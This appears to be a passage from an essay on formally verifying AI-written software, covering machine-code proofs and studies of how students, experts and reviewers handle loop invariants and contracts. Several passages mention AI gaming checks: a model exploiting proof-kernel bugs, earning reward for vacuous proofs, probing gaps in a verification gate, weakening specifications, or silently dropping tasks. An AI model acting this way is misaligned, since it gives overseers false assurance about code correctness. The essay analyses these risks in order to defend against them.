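In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, for instance to manage memory. The author found it by fuzzing a verified Lean version of zlib, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. According to a 2026 jmason.ie blog entry of the same title, which quotes the original, 105 million executions exposed no memory errors in the application's own code. They exposed two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was the overflow, and the other allowed a denial-of-service attack.

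This result reflects well on the proofs, but an attacker can also exploit bugs outside the verified part. The overflow was not a soundness bug, because it did not cause Lean's kernel to accept a false theorem. Keles writes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a model has found and exploited a kernel bug, and that a separate tool, comparator, is becoming the standard way to validate new proofs.

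Keles notes that seL4 and CompCert both turned out to have bugs, even though researchers had reviewed them closely for years and built other verified systems on them. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by about a thousand, and most of the new work will never get that kind of scrutiny.

### Proofs about machine code

One way to remove the compiler from the trusted base is to prove properties of its output. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification startup Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

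The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. The team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library, and every input under 64 MB. Fuzzing could never test all those inputs, since there are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes.

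Converting the tests also avoids much of the trouble with model-written contracts, because the tests already existed and Claude could not choose an easy property. But the property is modest, covering what Hoare called structural integrity plus whatever the assertions in the code check. A parser that exited normally without parsing any file could satisfy it. The proofs also cover only the code that these entry points can reach, with about two entry points per library.

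The failed proof attempts may have been as useful as the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library. Fixing the source code helps everyone who uses the library, whether or not they trust the proof.

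Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant that, like Lean, checks complete proofs with a small kernel. OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines, including around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Keles mentions a billion lines for the project. The kernel checks the proofs, so people don't need to read them, which would be impossible at this length.

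Two other results in the project cover more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, with a Verus proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python interpreter.

Such a proof needs a formal description of Python's behaviour, and only a comparison with CPython can show whether the description is right. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the other 850 or so were known edge cases. The agreement is impressive, but this is the one point where a proof isn't available, so the evidence is a large number of tests, as Tolmach and Klaus recommend for translations.

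### The machine in the proof and the machine on the desk

The no-crash proofs hold for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. According to OpenNET, the proofs do not cover multithreaded programs, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when the program starts) or hardware faults.

A more practical limit is that the proofs cover only RISC-V programs linked against musl, a simple C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Someone who compiles the same source code for a laptop gets a different program, which Claude's proofs do not cover. The RISC-V proof is still good evidence that this program is safe, since most memory errors come from the source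 code, but extending the proof's result to it again depends on the compiler.

Leip's employer, the security firm Zellic, has tried to close this gap with its partner V12. Their Lean model covers single-threaded x86 programs without dynamic linking. x86 has a much more complicated instruction set than RISC-V, and glibc makes even tiny programs long. Before a simple C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 tends to run around ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. For example, musl's start-up code compares two strings with a function of 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the version glibc picks for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

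In October 2026, after about six weeks, the team published a proof that covers one x86 program from when Linux starts it until it exits. It shows that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. The theorem allows the program to crash during start-up, but limits what it may do before crashing, such as what it prints. The proof assumes that the processor is the same model as the one in Zellic's test machine, that Linux doesn't refuse requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the process. Leip states these conditions openly, so readers can check whether their own systems meet them.

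In Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, as unmodified machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones. Their theorems cover security as well as crashes. One of the security properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.

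An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. That is far less to review than the proofs, but it is still a lot of dense mathematics, and a mistake in it could undermine the proofs. The processor description should at least be reusable, so people need to review it only once.

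### Long proofs and push-button checks

A machine-code proof and a push-button check divide the work differently.

| | Push-button check in Dafny or Verus | Anthropic and Theorem's machine-code proofs |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Annotations | The whole proof |
| What checks the result | VC generator and SMT solver | Rocq's kernel |
| Compiler | Trusted | Not trusted |
| Library code | Verified separately or assumed | Part of the compiled program, so the proof covers it |
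| Operating system and processor | Trusted, usually without a written model | Trusted, with a written model |
| Property in the main result | Whatever the contract requires | No crashes |

Push-button verifiers were originally meant to spare people the labour of writing complete proofs. Keles and Leip both argue that this labour is becoming less of an obstacle, and the cheap Lean proofs for VeriContest also suggest this. They see a further benefit in verifying machine code, because a single model of the processor covers programs from any language, including hand-written machine code.

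A machine-code proof applies to one exact file, and a new compiler version or a different optimisation setting can produce another file from the same source code. An agent then has to adapt the proof, which may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. With Dafny or Verus, the developer reruns the solver, and the annotations usually still work because they describe the source code, not the compiler's output. An update can also change the solver's result, as the CortenMM developers found, but the repair is much smaller.

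A short proof is also easier to learn from. Reading a Verus program's loop invariants can show someone why it is correct, but reading 33 lines of Rocq per machine instruction won't give them the same understanding. It therefore looks more practical to require push-button checking for code that changes every day. A machine-code proof suits a release of something like libsignal, which changes less often and which attackers have good reason to study.

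## What differs between a student and a model as author

RESOLVE's designers built its web verifier for students, who repair a failed proof much as a model does, by changing the invariant, rerunning the prover and checking what still fails. Researchers have recorded how students and a few experts do this, and those records help in deciding which parts of a classroom tool to keep when a model writes the annotations.

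### Students working alone

Kabbani and colleagues report the results of four assignments in which students at Clemson had to write loop invariants.

| Assignment | Correct | Invariant too weak | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output a queue | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Copy a queue | 90% | 10% | – |
| Reverse a sequence | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Application with its own mathematical definitions | 30% | – | 70% |

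The last assignment used mathematical definitions without the theorems the prover needed to reason about them, so the students had to judge their invariants without its help. Kabbani and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the low score, along with the harder mathematics and the complexity of the task. Models also depend on feedback, as GPT-5.5's results on VeriContest showed.

In *Tool-Aided Loop Invariant Development*, Fowler, Kraemer and colleagues (2021) examined the wrong answers one by one. Over three semesters, 272 students in 105 groups worked on an operation called Append, which moves the entries of a queue Q, one at a time, to the end of a queue P. The contract and the code were fixed, and the students had to replace the invariant "true" with one that worked. The answer is P o Q = #P o #Q, meaning that joining the two queues always gives the same string. If P starts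 as (1) and Q as (2, 3), they become (1, 2) and (3), then (1, 2, 3) and an empty queue.

The groups made about 250 attempts, of which 96 were right. These were the most common mistakes:

| Proposed invariant | Attempts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q together hold at most three entries (the precondition) | 21 | True, but too weak |
| P has grown, for example by one entry | 19 | True only after a particular pass |
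| The total length of P and Q never changes | 17 | True, but too weak |
| A formula that uses part of Q | 17 | Brings in an operator the proof doesn't need |
| P followed by Q is the original Q | 14 | True only if P was empty at the start |
| Q is not empty (the loop condition) | 13 | False when the loop ends |
| P is the original P followed by the original Q (the postcondition) | 11 | Usually false until the loop ends |

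Of the wrong answers, 48% were about the sizes of the queues, which cannot establish the order of the entries. Students often submitted several similar answers in a row. Many also began with the precondition or the postcondition. Fowler (2020), in *Learning Loop Invariants*, regards these as a useful starting place because students already understand them. ChatGPT-4o did the same when it copied an assertion into its invariant.

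Two of the wrong answers, the precondition and the constant total length, often came just before the right one. Both let the prover show that P had room for another entry, so only the postcondition's VC still failed. Fowler and colleagues suggest that this drew the students' attention to the part they had left out. In the first semester, almost every group had the answer by its seventh attempt.

Some groups found the invariant without being able to explain it. In the last semester, the researchers judged that the explanations from eight of the 43 groups showed no understanding. The 43 groups submitted 38 correct invariants, so the verifier had apparently accepted the same formula from at least three of these eight as from the other groups. Only four of the eight finished the next activity, compared with 30 of the other 35.

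### Students working with a model

Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, gave 14 master's students in Porto two Dafny problems, with 30 minutes for each. Every student could use GPT-4.1 on one problem, chosen at random, but not on the other. The average grade was 17.39 out of 20 with the model and 9.36 without it. All 14 students passed with the model, and five passed without it. (The paper gives the average gain as 5.04 points, but the two averages differ by 8.03, which is also the midpoint of the paper's confidence interval.)

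The model helped less when the students also had to write the contract. With GPT-4.1, they averaged 19.52 on the parts that supplied a contract and 15.26 on the parts that described the task in English. On the latter, their specifications scored about three points lower than their code.

One student pasted in the whole file with the words "solve this", and the model solved both parts of the problem. Another used a similar prompt and got a correct answer, but did not realise it was correct and told the model to revise it. A third scored 0 alone and 19 with the model, but still had little confidence in the solution. Twelve of the 14 pasted error messages back into the chat, manually running the repair loop that other systems automate. The model they used, GPT-4.1, is now old, and a current one would probably leave the student even less to do, in which case a teacher could learn almost nothing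 about the student from a verified program.

### Experts

Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, recorded every edit and verifier run by eight experts at Microsoft Research. Four worked in Verus and four in F*, another language whose verifier uses an SMT solver. Six help design or maintain the language they used. The tasks were small, such as binary search or finding the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list, but the average time per task ranged from 12 to 45 minutes, and three sessions ended without a complete proof.

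The experts ran the verifier often, 3.4 times a minute in F* and 9.1 times in Verus, where saving a file starts it. Jain and colleagues grouped the sessions by working style. "Rapid verifiers", who wrote less of the specification early on and ran the verifier most, succeeded in five of eight sessions. The experts who planned more succeeded in all nine of theirs. Jain and colleagues recommend that AI assistants also plan the specification first. But people who are stuck tend to run the verifier more, so the frequent runs may be a symptom of a hard task. Runs increased steeply towards the end of both failed Verus sessions.

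An AI agent that imitated the planners solved two of the F* tasks in seven and eight verifier runs, while plain o4-mini solved neither in 30. This is weak evidence for planning, because the agent's planner ran on o3, a stronger model, and could also look up documentation.

The experts also kept changing their specifications during the proof, sometimes because the proof had exposed a mistake and sometimes to make them easier to prove. A gate bars a model from making the second kind of change on its own. An expert who knows what the function is for can judge whether an easier specification still covers that purpose, but the verifier cannot check this when a model makes the change.

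### What changes when a model is the author

Students learn by making repairs themselves, so a good teaching tool may withhold information. *More Programming Than Programming* (Noble, Streader and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dafny course in Wellington in which students could submit an assignment as often as they liked. The submission system reported only how many assertions had verified and how many had not, because the teachers didn't want it to replace the students' own attempts at verification. When the verifier is a gate for a model's code, only the result matters, so there is no such reason to withhold information from the model.

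A model can make attempts much faster than a student. The groups working on Append averaged two or three attempts each in a class period. Claude Opus 5.5 typically finished a long Verus proof in minutes for under a dollar, and a team can run many copies of a model at once. But a model that tries hundreds of variations also has hundreds of chances to find one that exploits a gap in the gate.

Feedback for a model can also take a different form from feedback for a student. A student needs a short verification condition with few givens, stated in terms of queues rather than the arrays that store them. A model can read a long list of givens, a counterexample and the solver's measurements, as Claude did when it reorganised the Dafny proofs that were timing out. More text isn't always better, though. LORIS did well by showing the model which step of its argument was false, as a good teacher would.

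Students and models have different incentives, but perhaps less so than one would expect. A student gains little from a vacuous proof, one that establishes nothing about the code, because a teacher will grade it, while a model in training may get the full reward for one. Yet students also produce vacuous proofs. *The AutoProof Verifier* (Furia, Poskitt and Tschannen, 2015) describes a course at ETH Zürich in which nine groups specified and verified sorting algorithms in Eiffel. Three groups wrote contradictory specifications, so the verifier accepted their code without establishing anything about it. One group had added a precondition that no other object owned the array to be sorted, although the class already stated that its own object owned it. No input could satisfy both conditions, so any code would have verified.

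The teachers had supplied the ownership annotations to prevent such mistakes, but some groups changed them without understanding them. Many groups also got their proofs accepted by guesswork, adding every assertion they could think of. Nobody had rewarded these students for vacuous proofs, but trying things until the verifier accepts is enough to produce one. A gate should therefore check for contradictory contracts even if the model has never trained on a verifier's verdict.

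Students and models also differ in what they know about the intended behaviour, which is probably the most important difference for a gate. A student has a fixed assignment, and the teachers in Wellington either supplied the contract or compared the student's contract with a hidden one of their own. A model often starts from a vague request with no reference contract. A stronger model may guess the intention better or ask more useful questions, but someone still has to decide whether its contract is right.

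### The person who approves the contract

Someone reviewing a model's code is in much the same position as a student using RESOLVE's verifier. When a model reports that it cannot meet a contract, the reviewer has to decide from a failed verification condition whether the code, the contract or an invariant is at fault. Students practise this on Exchange and Append. A reviewer who can see that the invariant "the total length never changes" is true but too weak won't relax a contract merely because the model stopped there. RESOLVE's design for beginners, with short obligations and few givens, therefore still makes sense here, even if the model doesn't need it.

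The reviewer will mostly be reading postconditions, though, and programmers aren't very good at judging them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with English descriptions and postconditions from a language model. The participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better.

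The hardest example was a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1], but the incorrect postcondition requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition noticed the error.

In this experiment, a postcondition is "incorrect" if it rejects at least one right output. This covers contracts that describe a bug, such as one requiring the smallest number instead of the largest, but not contracts that are merely weak. For the function above, 92% of participants accepted the "correct" postcondition, which requires every returned element to be in both lists and the result to be sorted without repeats. An empty list always satisfies this, so a program that always returned an empty list would verify.

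Participants also rated how completely each postcondition covered the function's behaviour. For correct postconditions, these ratings correlated at 0.18 with an independent measure of how many bugs the postcondition would catch. Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign that programmers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones. The correlation is statistically clear but too weak to base a gate on.

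Having the model explain its contract in English doesn't seem to solve the problem. Explanations brought no overall improvement, and when they left out part of the postcondition, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without an explanation. These incomplete explanations also made people more confident.

Working through the logic may help more. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud while making 50 judgments in total. They were wrong in seven of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition, and in four of the other 38. A review tool could encourage such reasoning by showing some outputs the contract accepts and some it rejects, so the reviewer can look for a mistake in concrete cases.

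People also tend to approve formal specifications of other kinds. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether rules written in temporal logic, which describes how things may change over time, would always let a team win a simple game. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time. They leaned towards calling a specification valid. Those familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate but tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas in English or drawing them as decision trees made no clear difference. Most participants had little training and the logic is harder to read than an ordinary postcondition, so trained reviewers should do better with contracts.

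Given these results, high ratings from reviewers are not very reassuring. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students with training in formal verification rated machine-written specifications of C functions about as highly as the reference versions. The specifications may have been equally good, or the students may have missed the differences.

### Will reviewers rubber-stamp contracts?

Reviewers might approve contracts without reading them, as many already do with code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed on GitHub received no review. In repositories with both AI and human changes, 29% of the AI changes and 35% of the human ones received no review, and the paper's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each.

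About a quarter of human reviewers' comments on AI changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human changes. The counts don't measure how carefully anyone read the code, because a comment such as "looks good to me" counts as human review.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. If some uncertainty remained, 44% would block an AI change and 19% a human one. Reviewers' behavior gives some support for this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code.

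Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong changes when the code was complex. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of AI-written changes reach opposite conclusions even when they use the same dataset. The evidence shows that a lot of code, both AI-written and human-written, gets little human attention, and contracts could easily get just as little. It doesn't establish that people rubber-stamp AI code more than human code.

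Reviewers may pay more attention to a contract if it is short and stays the same while the code changes. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking, nobody read the generated code line by line. The main property was a conservation rule, and it and its proof carried over unchanged from one-time to scheduled operations, although the code grew substantially. The evidence that the code worked came from inspecting simulation output, so this is more an encouraging example than a test. Once specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped whole tasks or sections. A reviewer could easily miss such an omission because there is no wrong line to notice.

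Careful review can find faults that proofs miss. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a review of 300 problems for a benchmark in which each postcondition has an executable version and a theorem says that the two agree. Fourteen problems had errors in their specifications, and reviewers found 12 of them. In nine of those 12, the theorem had already been proved, but about the wrong statement. The other two errors surfaced only when somebody tried to prove the theorem.

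A second reviewer also helps. Xie and colleagues had two experts independently review each of 152 VeriContest postconditions that their tool could not test. The experts disagreed about 21 of them, including 10 of the 13 that turned out to be incomplete. A single reviewer would probably have missed some of those 10. However, both groups of reviewers were checking a benchmark, and had more time and more reason to look for faults than someone with a queue of changes to approve.

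A team could measure how often its reviewers rubber-stamp contracts by planting mistakes. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned experiment on how well engineers and models understand formal specifications. One of the specifications will contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory instead of reading the page. A review gate could do the same by occasionally sending a reviewer a contract with a known fault, recording whether the reviewer approves it, and blocking the merge either way.
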